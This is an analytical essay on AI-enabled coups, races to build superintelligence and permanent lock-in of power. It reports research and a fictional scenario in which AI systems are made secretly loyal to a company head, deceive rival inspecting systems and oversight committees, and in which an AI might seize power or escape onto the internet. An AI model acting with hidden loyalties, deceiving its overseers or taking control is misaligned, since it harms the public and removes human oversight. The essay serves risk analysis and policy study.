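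In the first experiment, with 478 people, leaders behaved worse when they had more followers or more options. The second, with 240 people, tracked leaders over repeated decisions. Leaders who scored higher on honesty made fewer harmful choices at the start, but honesty did not protect them from the effect of power. Leaders behaved worst when they had both a lot of power and high testosterone.

Bendahan and colleagues explain this by supposing that breaking a social norm causes discomfort and that power reduces it. A leader would keep taking more until the discomfort outweighed the extra money. Leaders in their research knew what other people thought a responsible leader should do, so ignorance of the norm can't explain why they broke it.

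Another explanation, which Mead et al. (2018) investigated, is that power corrupts by inflating narcissism, particularly people's sense that they are entitled to special treatment. According to the University of Melbourne's *Power corrupts because it inflates narcissism*, the researchers told 206 people that they had the best score on a leadership test. They told half that they would be "boss" of a group task, with control over their subordinates and the rewards, and the other half that everyone would have equal control. The explanation is plausible, but Mead et al. stress that not everyone misuses power.

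Earlier experiments are weaker evidence. According to Bendahan and colleagues, many of them only asked people to imagine or remember having power, and measured their behavior when little or nothing was at stake. Other researchers have also failed to reproduce some famous findings in this field. For example, an experiment with 42 people suggested that standing in an expansive "power pose" raises testosterone and makes people take more risks, but a later one with 200 people found neither effect.

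Even the better experiments are very different from controlling the world. The participants briefly had power over small sums of money, and they knew that researchers were recording their decisions. A real leader would have much more to gain from abusing its position, but might also feel much more responsible for the result. Still, the experiments suggest that it is risky to rely on a leader's good record from before it had power. If half of those who seize control are benevolent, as in the example above, and power corrupts one in five of the benevolent ones, 40 per cent of all those who seize control remain benevolent.

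### Ruling without anyone's help

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI, raises the same concern as Amodei, that AI could replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse an order. Dictators also depend on ordinary workers, but once AI systems and robots can do those workers' jobs, strikes and civil disobedience would achieve little. The new ruler could even replace the allies who helped with the coup.

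Suppose a plot needs 20 people and each has an independent 80 per cent chance of going along with it. The chance that all 20 do is about 1 per cent. If AI reduces the number needed to three, the chance rises to 51 per cent. Real plotters choose their accomplices carefully, so the first figure is too low, but needing fewer people would still make a plot much easier.

Refusal by staff and soldiers also affects which leaders succeed, because people are presumably more willing to help with a good cause than a bad one. Suppose 80 per cent of candidates are benevolent, but the others are four times as likely to try. If staff and soldiers would block 60 per cent of attempts by benevolent leaders and 90 per cent of attempts by others, candidates of both kinds are equally likely to succeed, so 80 per cent of successful leaders are benevolent. If AI makes the staff and soldiers unnecessary, they can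 no longer block anyone, and the benevolent share falls to 50 per cent.

Forethought describes three ways in which AI could make a coup easier. One is that institutions openly build AI systems that obey their leaders. A head of state could reasonably argue that military robots should follow the commander-in-chief, and designers might leave it unclear what the robots should do if an order is illegal.

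AI systems could also be secretly loyal to someone. The head of an AI company might order the AI systems that do its research to build this loyalty into the next generation, which could pass it on to its own successors. Eventually, an army might buy robots whose real loyalties no inspector could detect. In 2025, Forethought judged that it would still be very difficult to do this to a prominent system without anyone noticing, but expected it to become easier as AI took over the research.

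The remaining danger is that only a few people have access to the most capable AI. They could use it to design weapons, break into military systems or plan a political campaign, while everyone else had only weaker systems to resist them with. They would not need to defeat a whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept the rest of the army from intervening.

To prevent this, Forethought proposes that AI developers

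- write rules against helping with coups into the documents that define how their models should behave, and have several independent groups test whether the models comply;
- check their models, training data and code for secret loyalties;
- use security that works even against their own senior executives; and
- share information about their models, and access to them, with several independent groups.

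Governments should require all this by law or as a condition of buying AI. They should also build up technical expertise in the legislature as well as the executive, buy military AI from more than one supplier, and make sure no single person controls enough of it to stage a coup. Forethought believes such measures could reduce the risk to very low levels if work on them starts early. It gives no calculation for this, and concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards. But it suggests that some leaders would never think of seizing power unless they saw a clear opportunity, in which case even imperfect safeguards would help.

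These safeguards make early stabilization safer but also harder. If several groups have access to the best AI, none of them is likely to gain a decisive lead (L). Forethought advises governments not to merge AI development into a single project unless other risks require it, while Aschenbrenner's plan depends on such a merger. Someone who expects strong safeguards should therefore raise their estimate of N and lower their estimate of L.

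### The head of an AI company as dictator

The safeguards matter most when a leader's good and bad motives favor the same action. *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (Kastner, 2025) is a fictional story about such a case. The chief executive of a leading AI company wants to cure diseases and bring about the best possible future for humankind, but he also likes being in control. By July 2027 he fears that the government will take over his company or use its AI for political ends. He has private access to a version of the AI that never refuses a request, and he orders it to make the company's future systems loyal to him.

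He tells himself that he can decide later whether to use this loyalty. When the government sets up an oversight committee a few months later, its members believe they share control, but the AI already works for him. Rival companies ask to inspect it, and it deceives their weaker systems. By the end, presidents and foreign governments defer to him, so he never needs to stage an open coup.

At the start of the story, the leader has some concern for others, but he is barely open to correction and unwilling to give up power. Those last two failings cause most of the harm. People still enjoy peace, new medicines and great wealth, though Kastner warns that a real dictatorship of this kind could involve brainwashing or genocide.

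Team members at the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that published the story, have guessed how likely the head of an AI company is to use AI to become dictator, provided that AI itself doesn't take over. Their guesses range from 2 to 20 per cent. The probability is higher if small groups count as well as individuals. The overall probability is the guess multiplied by the chance of avoiding an AI takeover. If that chance is 70 per cent, for example, the range becomes 1.4 to 14 per cent.

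These are a few people's guesses, not the output of a model, and they vary tenfold. The story depends on four assumptions: developers can give AI the goals they intend, nobody can reliably check what goals it has, one company has a commanding lead, and that company's head is hungry for power. Kastner admits to some tension between the first two, since people who can't check an AI's goals will find it hard to know whether they set them successfully.

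A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* thought that subtle manipulation by a loyal AI would multiply the odds of a chief executive becoming dictator by ten at most. If those odds start at one in a thousand, they would rise to only about one in a hundred. The commenter had little confidence in this guess, because nobody knows how easily someone could shift political power by, for example, adjusting what people see on social media.

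A chief executive might also be afraid to attempt a takeover. From the outside, an AI helping its owner take over looks the same as one that is using him and will turn on him later, so he would have to risk everything on its loyalty without being able to check it. The AI Futures Project thinks a government that took the problem seriously could prevent such a takeover, and that this would be considerably easier than preventing AI from having the wrong goals.

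The founders of OpenAI worried that a leader in AI might abuse its power long before their own AI could give them such power. In an email that the AI Futures Project quotes from court documents, Ilya Sutskever argued against any structure that would let the recipient make himself dictator. Ruling out such structures is sensible because it doesn't require anyone to judge the leader's character.

### Whether an AI would be a better ruler than a person

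If the people who take power are likely to be worse than average, an AI that took power for itself might conceivably do less harm. Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, leans towards this view, although he calls his argument a rough research note. He first compares AI with the average person. Evolution rewarded people for being selfish when they could get away with it, and ordinary life often still does, whereas AI developers can watch a model throughout its training and try to reward only good behaviour. He thinks today's models are more patient, honest and selfless than most people.

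But a person or AI that takes over would not be average, and correcting for this changes both sides of the comparison. An AI that seizes power has probably escaped its developers' attempts to align it, so its values may be bad in other ways too. People know much less about the values future AI might have than about the range of human values, so the worst AI values could be much worse than the worst human ones.

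Suppose we score people and AIs on how good their values are, and each group's scores follow a bell curve. Humans average 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and AIs average 60 with a standard deviation of 25. If only those who score below 30 would seize power, the humans who would do so would average about 26 and the AIs about 18. In this example, AIs have better values on average, but those that would seize power have worse values than the humans who would, because AI scores vary so much more.

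Davidson sketches an argument of this form and then partly withdraws it. He thinks an AI's decision to seize power depends more on whether it accepts human control and respects rules than on how good its long-term goals are. If so, a takeover would be strong evidence that the training in obedience had failed, but only moderate evidence that the AI had bad values. If obedience and values were completely unrelated, the values of the AIs that seized power would still average 60.

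He expects people willing to take over the world to be far more likely than others to be narcissistic, manipulative and callous. Some may also be vengeful or sadistic, traits he considers less likely in an AI. He allows that a ruler with secure power and great wealth would have less reason to mistreat people. He also thinks an AI would make fewer stupid mistakes, although a human ruler could avoid them too by taking an AI's advice.

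Davidson himself raises one of the most serious problems, which is that developers may train future models mostly on automated tasks, such as writing software, that reward success rather than kindness. Models trained this way might care about finishing tasks efficiently and fill the future with activity that is worthless to people. He still expects them to pick up some human values.

Commenters on the LessWrong version of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* were less hopeful. One wrote that the argument works only if alignment is easy, because if it is hard, an AI that takes over is likely to have worse values as well as a stronger tendency to take over. Others pointed out that trained systems often learn something their developers did not intend. A system meant to recognize tumours, for instance, may learn to recognize the rulers in the photographs. A capable AI might also behave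 well throughout training whatever its goals, which would make today's good behaviour poor evidence of what it would do with absolute power.

A commenter also objected that AI is much more likely than a human ruler to kill everyone, because almost no human wants humanity to die out. Another replied that no human has ever had enough power to test this. Even Hitler needed an inner circle, and a tyrant who could replace people with AI companions might keep very few people alive. The first commenter answered that any survivors could one day live under something better, while extinction is permanent. Human rulers also die and change their minds, though one with a superhuman AI might ask it how to avoid both.

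The objections seem strong enough to leave Davidson's conclusion in doubt, particularly because extinction rules out any recovery.

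## How seeking a decisive lead changes the danger

Trying for a decisive lead can make catastrophe more likely even if the attempt fails. Rivals who learn of the plan may rush their own development, steal the leader's work or attack the leader, and the leader's staff may take risks to stay ahead. Anyone who lowers their estimate of the probability of catastrophe because early stabilization might succeed should also raise it to account for the harm from failed attempts.

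### What the plan does to a company and its rivals

Critch argued against such plans in a 2022 essay, the predecessor to *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*. He had heard dozens of people, at least a dozen of them serious, give the same argument for a forcible shutdown. He accepts its starting premise that AGI could cause human extinction unless its makers align it very carefully. He also accepts that if other projects continue after the first group builds safe AGI, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI that kills everyone. In the usual argument, the first group allows those projects to continue, but Critch would say that the world does.

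He rejects the conclusion that the first group should therefore use its AGI to destroy the other projects' hardware, arguing that the group doesn't have to do everything itself. Before it has AGI, it will probably develop other surprising capabilities. It can demonstrate these to influential outsiders who had not believed they were possible, and those outsiders can then help regulate the technology.

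Critch also thinks that merely intending to use force does damage. He has in mind hacking into competitors' systems, sending tiny robots to wreck their chips, running AI-written media campaigns to get them closed down, and threatening any of these. A company with such plans has to hire people who will at least tolerate a hostile attitude to the rest of the world, and those people will find it hard to work with other institutions in good faith. As the company grows and people leave for other jobs, colleagues may start to treat a newcomer's ordinary doubts as disloyalty. If the company gets a powerful system, its staff will feel pressure to use it before competitors can defend themselves.

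People who leave also take knowledge of the plan with them. Competitors who learn of it have reason to fear for their property, and even for their physical safety if an attack on their hardware goes wrong. They are likely to become more desperate and take more risks, especially if each company also wants to win so it can apply its own theory of how to make AI safe.

Critch predicts these effects but doesn't measure them. The effect on rivals seems the most convincing, since AI companies have trouble keeping secrets and anyone who learned of such a plan would react badly. The effects on staff are less certain. Armed forces have planned attacks for generations without disintegrating, though they answer to governments and laws that a company planning a secret attack would have to evade. In 2022 Critch was relieved that the leading companies did not seem to hold this philosophy, but three years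 later Amadori and colleagues counted OpenAI among several that had declared such an aim.

Critch supports developing devices that could quickly disable computer hardware over a wide area, such as non-nuclear electromagnetic pulse weapons, in case an AGI escapes onto the internet or an irresponsible country builds one unsafely. But he objects to AI companies planning to build and use these devices. A public body would be less biased in deciding which projects are dangerous than a company judging its competitors, though it would still need some way to act in countries that did not recognize its authority.

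### Whether outsiders would act in time

Critch's alternative depends on governments responding to evidence. In *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (2022), Soares doubts that they would. *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website for his later book with Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is similarly pessimistic. It suggests that humanity might respond to a large and fairly unambiguous warning from AI about as well as it responded to COVID, which came after experts had worried for years about careless laboratories and research that makes viruses more dangerous.

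A commenter on *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* objected that COVID shows only that governments are not reliably rational and fast, and that anyone who calls them hopeless must also consider the cases where they acted strongly against a threat. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 was a partial test. By the end of September, the American government had settled for a voluntary accord and talks with China, and it isn't clear how much the break-in influenced either.

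Time is the harder problem. One commenter on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* expects AGI to destroy the world within a few years of somebody learning how to build it, unless someone completes a pivotal act or process first. Careful projects will already be slower than careless ones, so any unnecessary hurdle could make them irrelevant or lead them to cut corners. The commenter compares this to American regulators' ban on some COVID tests early in the pandemic, which reduced the harm from bad tests but caused much more harm through the lack of testing. Similarly, a rule against pivotal acts might make careful projects less likely to cause a disaster but increase the overall chance of one.

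The argument is much weaker if disaster is unlikely by default. It also doesn't justify the step that Critch rejected, because his alternative may fail if outsiders are slow, but that doesn't make a company's attack more likely to work. A company could start showing its evidence to outsiders years before it had to choose.

### A race in which the leader cuts safety

In a simple mathematical model, a rival's fear of losing can make the leader less careful. The model, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), has *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random ability *c* between 0 and *µ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

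Each team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the others. A team doesn't care who wins if *e* is 0, and thinks a rival's safe success would be as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose two teams know each other's abilities, the leader is ahead by 0.3, and *e* is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, its rival can win only by going below 0.3, and winning that way would be worth about 0.3 to the rival. Losing would give the rival a 60 per cent chance of an outcome worth 0.5, which is also worth 0.3, so it has nothing to gain by overtaking. If the leader chose 0.7 instead, the rival could win with a safety level of nearly 0.4, which would be worth more to it than the 0.35 it would get by losing. The highest safety level the leader can choose without giving its rival a reason to overtake is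 its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1.

Now suppose the rival learns that the leader intends to shut it down after winning, and its enmity rises to 1. The leader can then maintain a safety level of only 0.3, so the chance of disaster rises from 40 to 70 per cent. The size of the increase in enmity is invented, but this is the effect Critch worried about.

The size of the lead also depends on chance. If *µ* is 1, the greatest possible difference in ability is worth as much as dropping every precaution, and the formulas give these chances of disaster:

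| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0 per cent | 56 per cent | 42 per cent |
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50 per cent | 67 per cent | 67 per cent |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60 per cent | 72 per cent | 67 per cent |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80 per cent | 83 per cent | 83 per cent |

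More enmity between teams always makes disaster more likely, and adding teams usually does too. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that disaster also becomes more likely when teams know more about their own and their rivals' capabilities. A team that knows it is weak takes greater risks, and so does a leader that knows a rival is close behind. This complicates early stabilization, because a leader would need to know a great deal about its rivals to stop them.

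The result depends heavily on the assumption that precautions slow a team down. If ability matters much more than cutting corners, the danger shrinks. For example, two teams with *e* at 1 and no information take every precaution once *µ* reaches 2. In the model, the teams also cannot stay out of the race or enforce an agreement, and a disaster is never worse than losing to the most hated rival. A team that thought extinction was far worse than losing would be more careful.

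### Why the race may defeat its own purpose

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, consider whether states should enter the race. They start from two assumptions generally shared by people who want the United States to race: superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and states are well informed and care most about their own survival. They don't defend these assumptions, but argue that anyone who accepts them should expect a race to be disastrous.

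The assumptions behind seeking a decisive lead make war more likely. An AI that could overcome a nuclear deterrent would threaten the existence of every nuclear-armed rival, so a rival might attack data centres and chip factories before the AI was finished. It might expect a cyberattack or a limited conventional strike not to escalate, which would make attacking more tempting. The leader could avoid an attack if its rivals did not understand the importance of superintelligence, but then it would have less reason to race. It could try to keep the project secret, but huge data centres are hard to hide. Its rivals might also hold back from attacking because they expected to win the race, but then the race would be so close that no one would have time for safety.

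Better security would not necessarily reduce the danger. It could stop rivals from keeping up by stealing the leader's work, but that would give them more reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about an AI race in which the states that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

Under the same assumptions, the leader is also more likely to lose control of its AI. A decisive advantage over rivals with nearly equal AI would probably require extremely fast improvement, which would leave little time to work out how to control the new system. Even if the leader kept control, the few people in charge of the AI would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, which could threaten the democracy they meant to defend.

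Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each would prefer to hold back if it expected the other to. In their example, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the state that holds back gets 0. (Their printed table contradicts their text by swapping these last two numbers.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will hold back is more than one in nine. If mutual restraint were worth only 3 to each state, that chance would have to be more than one in two.

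Even imperfect inspections could therefore give states enough confidence to hold back. The paper argues that such agreements work best when a weapon is easy to distinguish from civilian technology and a country's economy doesn't depend on it. It predicts that a superintelligence project would meet both conditions. That seems doubtful, because companies already use their largest data centres to develop commercial models, and an inspector might not recognise when a commercial project had become dangerous. The paper also acknowledges that better algorithms could make control harder.

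It also doesn't follow that there is no reason to race just because rivals are unaware. A government might want to get ahead of a rival that could start racing later. Rendall and colleagues do not think China is yet determined to race to superintelligence, and they suggest that policymakers may dismiss the idea as science fiction. This makes a war to prevent superintelligence less likely for now. But an American race could convince Chinese leaders to take superintelligence seriously, perhaps leaving them little time to decide how to respond.

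### Threatening to sabotage the leader

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, suggest that the threat of sabotage could deter states from trying to dominate others through AI. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with mutually assured destruction. If a state did try, its rivals would sabotage its project, perhaps with covert cyberattacks at first and eventually by striking its data centres.

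This might not work. A breakthrough inside an ordinary-looking data centre is harder to recognise than a nuclear attack, so a rival might strike too early or too late. If progress became ten times as fast and a government took six weeks to confirm its suspicions, the leader would meanwhile make more progress than it now makes in a year. Sabotage might also do little lasting damage, since developers keep copies of their models and can move their work to hidden or better-defended sites. Rendall and colleagues think it is unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough.

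States would find it harder to make credible threats of more destructive attacks. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. But they point out that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think a state might take that risk again if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself very rapidly. They also worry that an AI race could turn a crisis over Taiwan and its chip factories into a war.

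If the threat of sabotage worked, early stabilization would be less likely, because no state could get far enough ahead to impose it (L). The threat might still prevent catastrophe by holding back every superintelligence project, but only while governments could reliably recognize such projects and were willing to keep attacking them. Governments would also have to stop careful projects as readily as careless ones, since both could threaten them.

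### Promising not to threaten anyone's survival

A leader could try to make an attack less likely by reassuring its rivals. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States could promise not to use AI to "trample" other countries, meaning to threaten their survival, even if it could easily do so. They say governments should consider this alongside other ways to avoid war, but do not claim it is the best one.

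Such a promise is hard to believe because it has to hold after the balance of power has changed. A government may value its reputation today because it needs other countries, but a decisive advantage would remove much of that need. Its intentions could also change if new people took office or if the same people became more ambitious once they had power.

Spending money to prove good intentions would not solve the problem. Suppose avoiding an attack is worth 10 to a peaceful leader, but 60 to an aggressive one because it could go on to dominate everyone. The aggressive leader would match whatever the peaceful one was willing to spend. A public promise could work better because breaking it would have consequences, but voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary. Patell and Guest think a deposit that the leader would lose if it attacked is more promising, but the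 deposit would have to be worth more to the leader than domination.

The leader could reassure its rivals most strongly by making itself unable to violate their sovereignty. Developers might build AI systems that lack the necessary abilities, or that refuse to use them whoever gives the order. More modestly, they could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how models should behave. But users can still get models to do things that their developers tried to prevent. Rivals would also need to know that the leader had no secret systems, that its AI had not invented some other weapon, and that the next generation of systems would have the same limits.

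Partial assurance may be enough if rivals are unsure about the danger. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50 per cent chance that the United States would get it, and a 50 per cent chance that it would then use it to trample others. The overall risk is 10 per cent. If American promises reduced the last figure to 20 per cent, the overall risk would fall to 4 per cent, which might be low enough to persuade the rival not to attack.

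These guarantees, however, are difficult to combine with early stabilization. A leader could promise to stop dangerous AI projects and otherwise leave other countries alone, but stopping those projects without the countries' consent would violate their sovereignty. An AI that reliably respected sovereignty would refuse to sabotage a foreign laboratory, so the most convincing guarantee would also prevent the leader from carrying out its plan. If the guarantee made an exception for AI projects, rivals would wonder what other exceptions the leader might make.

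### When racing still looks rational

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when a selfish state would do better to pause. Two states each choose whether to race or pause. A state that races accepts a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if it wins, while a state that pauses makes its AI completely safe. Racing makes a state more likely to win, but the result also depends on who is ahead and how uncertain the technology is (*σ*). A safe victory is worth 1, a safe defeat is worth 1 − *W*, and *C* is each state's loss in a catastrophe.

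If *W* is 1, defeat is worth nothing. A *C* of 2 then means that going from defeat to catastrophe would be twice as bad as going from victory to defeat. For two equally capable states, the formulas give the following thresholds.

| Conditions | Pausing is better if the rival pauses | Pausing is better even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| *W* = 1, *σ* = 0.1 | *C* above 1.6 | *C* above 8.9 |
| *W* = 0.7, *σ* = 0.1 | *C* above 0.8 | *C* above 5.9 |
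| *W* = 1, *σ* = 0.2 | *C* above 0.8 | *C* above 2.2 |

Below the first threshold, both states race. Between the two thresholds, each state wants to do whatever the other does, as in Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma. Above the second threshold, both pause without needing to trust each other. Pausing is easier to justify when losing is less terrible or when neither state can be sure of winning by racing.

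A clear leader may pause while its rival keeps going. If the leader is ahead by 0.2 in the first case, its chance of winning is 88 per cent when both make the same choice and falls to 62 per cent if only its rival races. For values of *C* between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the rival races. The leader would then have good reason to want a way to stop its rival, even though the leader itself would prefer not to race.

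These numbers depend on the model's assumptions. If racing carried a 5 per cent risk instead of 15, the first threshold in the first case would rise from 1.6 to 2.9, even though racing would then bring less extra speed. The model also assumes that a pause removes all the risk and that the race ends when one state succeeds. The second assumption is a large one, because getting everyone else to stop is what early stabilization would have to achieve. Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of losing control is growing, citing open letters, opinion polls and the creation of government safety institutes. Most of this evidence comes from 2023 and 2024, and it shows concern more clearly than willingness to give up an advantage.

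Racing therefore still looks rational to a state that considers defeat nearly as bad as extinction, thinks it can probably control its own AI, expects its rival to race regardless, and doubts that the rival will attack or steal its work. In Katzke and Futerman's example, the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent risk of losing control. It also believes that if it doesn't build one, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will, which it considers as bad as losing control itself, whether or not China keeps control. On those figures, the United States should build because that carries the lower risk.

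The case for building weakens if racing carries other risks. Adding a 5 per cent chance of war and an 8 per cent chance of despotism at home would raise the total risk of building to about 21 per cent, though both figures are invented and assumed to be independent of the other risks. The case is also weaker for anyone who cares more about human survival than about which country leads. If China would be just as likely to lose control, the chance of that happening would be 2 per cent if the United States held back and 10 per cent if it went ahead. And if inspections could reduce the chance of a Chinese project from 20 per cent to below 10, the United States would do better to hold back even on its own interests alone.

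## How long control would last and whether it could be handed back

Even a well-meaning leader that won without a war would have to stay in control until dangerous AI was no longer a threat. A single strike would delay dangerous development by only a few years, so control might have to last for decades. But any regime stable enough to last that long could be very hard to remove once the danger had passed.

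### Too short for safety, too long for the ruled

A regime with a 1 per cent chance of ending in any given year has about a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century (0.99 to the hundredth power). If researchers need the whole century to make AI safe, the regime will probably end too soon. If they need only twenty years and the regime survives that long, it has a 37 per cent chance of lasting another hundred years after that.

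Making the regime more stable helps it last until the research is finished, but also makes it more likely to persist afterwards. For a 95 per cent chance of lasting the twenty years, its yearly chance of ending must be no more than about 0.26 per cent. At that rate, it has a 77 per cent chance of lasting another century after the research is finished.

National constitutions give some idea of how long political arrangements have lasted. In *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton put the predicted life expectancy of a national constitution since 1789 at nineteen years. Lifespans differ greatly by region. The legal scholar Brian Christopher Jones found that 95 constitutions in Western Europe and North America had lasted 43 years on average.

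The table below converts both averages into yearly rates, on the simplifying assumption that the risk stays the same every year.

| Yearly chance of ending | Lasts 20 years | Lasts 100 years | Lasts 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 per cent (19 years on average) | 34 per cent | 0.4 per cent | Almost no chance |
| 2.3 per cent (43 years on average) | 62 per cent | 10 per cent | Almost no chance |
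| 1 per cent | 82 per cent | 37 per cent | 0.004 per cent |
| 0.1 per cent | 98 per cent | 90 per cent | 37 per cent |

The figures suggest that a leader relying on ordinary political institutions would be unlikely to keep control for a century, although they describe constitutions rather than regimes, and a country can replace either one and keep the other. Elkins and his co-authors found that constitutions can last longer if they are flexible, specific and inclusive. A leader that had just imposed a halt on unwilling countries would find it difficult to be inclusive.

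Nobody knows how long the research would take, so it may be more useful to compare the chance that researchers finish in a given year with the chance that the regime ends. If those chances are 5 per cent and 1 per cent, the researchers' chance of finishing first is about 5/(5 + 1), or 83 per cent. If the regime is only as durable as the average constitution, that falls to about half.

### How AI could make control permanent

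Lock-in is a state in which nobody can displace certain values, institutions or rulers for an extremely long time. *AGI and Lock-in*, an October 2022 paper by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman on the Forethought website, makes the standard argument that AI could bring this about. It uses a slightly looser definition, under which a feature of the world is locked in once its long-run future is much less uncertain than before. One country's victory over another could count, even if the winner's government later changed a great deal.

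Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) restates their argument. It assumes a power that already dominates the world and wants to keep some constitution in force for ever. This power trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to aim to enforce it, then stores several copies of the AGI's weights, the numbers that determine how the system behaves.

A written constitution preserves only words, which later judges may read differently. Stored weights also preserve the reader. They are digital, so copies can be exact, and anyone with an intact copy can replace a damaged one. If five copies each have a 1 per cent chance of being lost in a year, and the leader replaces lost copies every year, the chance of losing all five at once is one in 10 billion a year. Over a million years, that adds up to one in 10,000. (This assumes that the losses are independent, and a war or a shared software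 fault could make them happen together.)

Next, the leader gives the AGI power to enforce the constitution. The AGI could run the country itself, or the leader could build every military and police robot to obey the constitution, consult the AGI in disputes, and stop anyone from building armed machines that don't obey the constitution.

These enforcers would keep learning, and their goals might drift. To correct this, the leader could reload the original AGI from storage and have it check them. Forethought compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to explain the American constitution instead of asking the Supreme Court.

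The remaining threat is from outside, but a power that dominates the world has no rivals to conquer it. Even without such a power, a country could lock in its own institutions if defence became much easier than attack. Two countries could also bind themselves to a permanent treaty if each could inspect the other's military AI well enough to know it would comply.

### What the argument takes for granted

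The most doubtful technical premise is that the AGI has the goal its makers intended, while the least doubtful is that a file can be stored for thousands of years. Giving the AGI the intended goal is the alignment problem, with the added difficulty that the system would preserve an unnoticed mistake as reliably as everything else.

Using the original AGI as a judge could also change it. Someone from 1789 would have to learn a great deal about the modern world before they could say how the US Constitution applies to the internet, and they might think differently by then. An AGI reloaded after a thousand years would also have to learn enough to judge new cases, and it would then no longer be quite the original. This probably doesn't prevent lock-in of simple rules, such as who is in charge, but it makes the exact preservation of subtle values less certain.

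The other premises are political. Somebody has to gain control over nearly all armed force, want to keep it permanently, and stay united with their allies long enough to install the system. Until the system is running, the people building it can refuse, leak the plan or change the AGI's goals. The argument therefore gives good reason to think lock-in would be possible with aligned AGI, but does much less to show how likely it is. Holden Karnofsky, who argues that this may be the most important century in history, admits in *Weak point in “most important century”* that lock-in is among the weakest parts of his case and that his main treatment of it is "pretty hand-wavy".

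Forethought cites how often rulers have tried in the past as evidence that they would try again. For example, Pope Innocent III launched a crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, which killed about 200,000 of them between 1209 and 1229. By 1350 their religion had disappeared from Europe.

A well-meaning leader would also have a respectable reason to keep power, because handing it over might let a fascist regime take it later. Good intentions could therefore make the leader less willing to step down.

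Rulers could also gain permanent control in stages. They might secure their position for ten years, use those years to secure the next twenty, and use those to secure another forty. Forethought calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If the chance of losing power is 10 per cent in the first period and halves in each later one, the regime has about an 81 per cent chance of never ending. If the yearly risk instead stays constant, however small it is, the regime is certain to end eventually.

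This process could begin before the technology for permanent rule exists, for instance when a leader sets up surveillance to find dangerous AI projects.

Early stabilization might itself hinder lock-in, because the lock-in argument assumes highly advanced AI. A leader that stopped at the level needed to police everyone else might never develop some of the tools that lock-in requires. But it would have to halt development in its own laboratories too, and the previous sections give little reason to expect that.

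### What ended earlier regimes

Past rulers lost power because they died, their successors wanted something different, people revolted, or an enemy defeated them. AI could weaken each of these causes, though not all at the same time.

A ruler's death would matter less if an AI could go on ruling as the ruler would have. Forethought imagines Stalin training an AI to imitate his personality and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of it. Medical advances might also keep a human ruler alive indefinitely, but they require slow experiments, so an AI imitation could come much earlier.

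A ruler could control the succession even after death by designing their successors. Most new minds might be AI systems whose makers choose their preferences, and parents might eventually be able to choose their children's. Choosing preferences this way would also remove a source of moral change, since new generations often drop views that older people never give up. People might even make their own beliefs permanent. A religious zealot, for example, could alter their brain so that no evidence would ever make them doubt.

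AI soldiers and workers would make revolt much harder, as the section on benevolence explained. If the regime also designed all its citizens to approve of it, revolt could disappear altogether, and the regime would not need to watch them.

Of the causes that could end the leader's control, early stabilization would most directly affect outside defeat, because the leader begins by disarming its rivals in AI. But the leader might still face nuclear states, and rivals that gave up AI could rebuild it in secret. The blog post *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* objects that even a power that dominated Earth would not rule for ever, because it would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years. This may be true, but a billion years is effectively permanent for anyone deciding whether to allow such a regime.

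Settling space could also protect a regime from defeat. If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever settles them first might keep them indefinitely. Forethought estimates that the Sun produces enough energy in minutes or hours to send small spacecraft to every star system in the galaxy at close to the speed of light. A leader who was only briefly ahead on Earth could therefore settle other star systems first and keep control of them permanently.

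Some causes of collapse would be harder to remove. The ruling group could split, its AI could have a hidden fault, or the ruler could change their mind. Forethought doubts that a dictator would reflect much, since nobody could make them listen to opposing arguments. In its early years, the regime would also face most of the older dangers, because AI could not yet replace enough people or extend anyone's life. The yearly rates for constitutions are therefore a more useful guide to the first decades than to the distant future.

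### Protecting the future without choosing it

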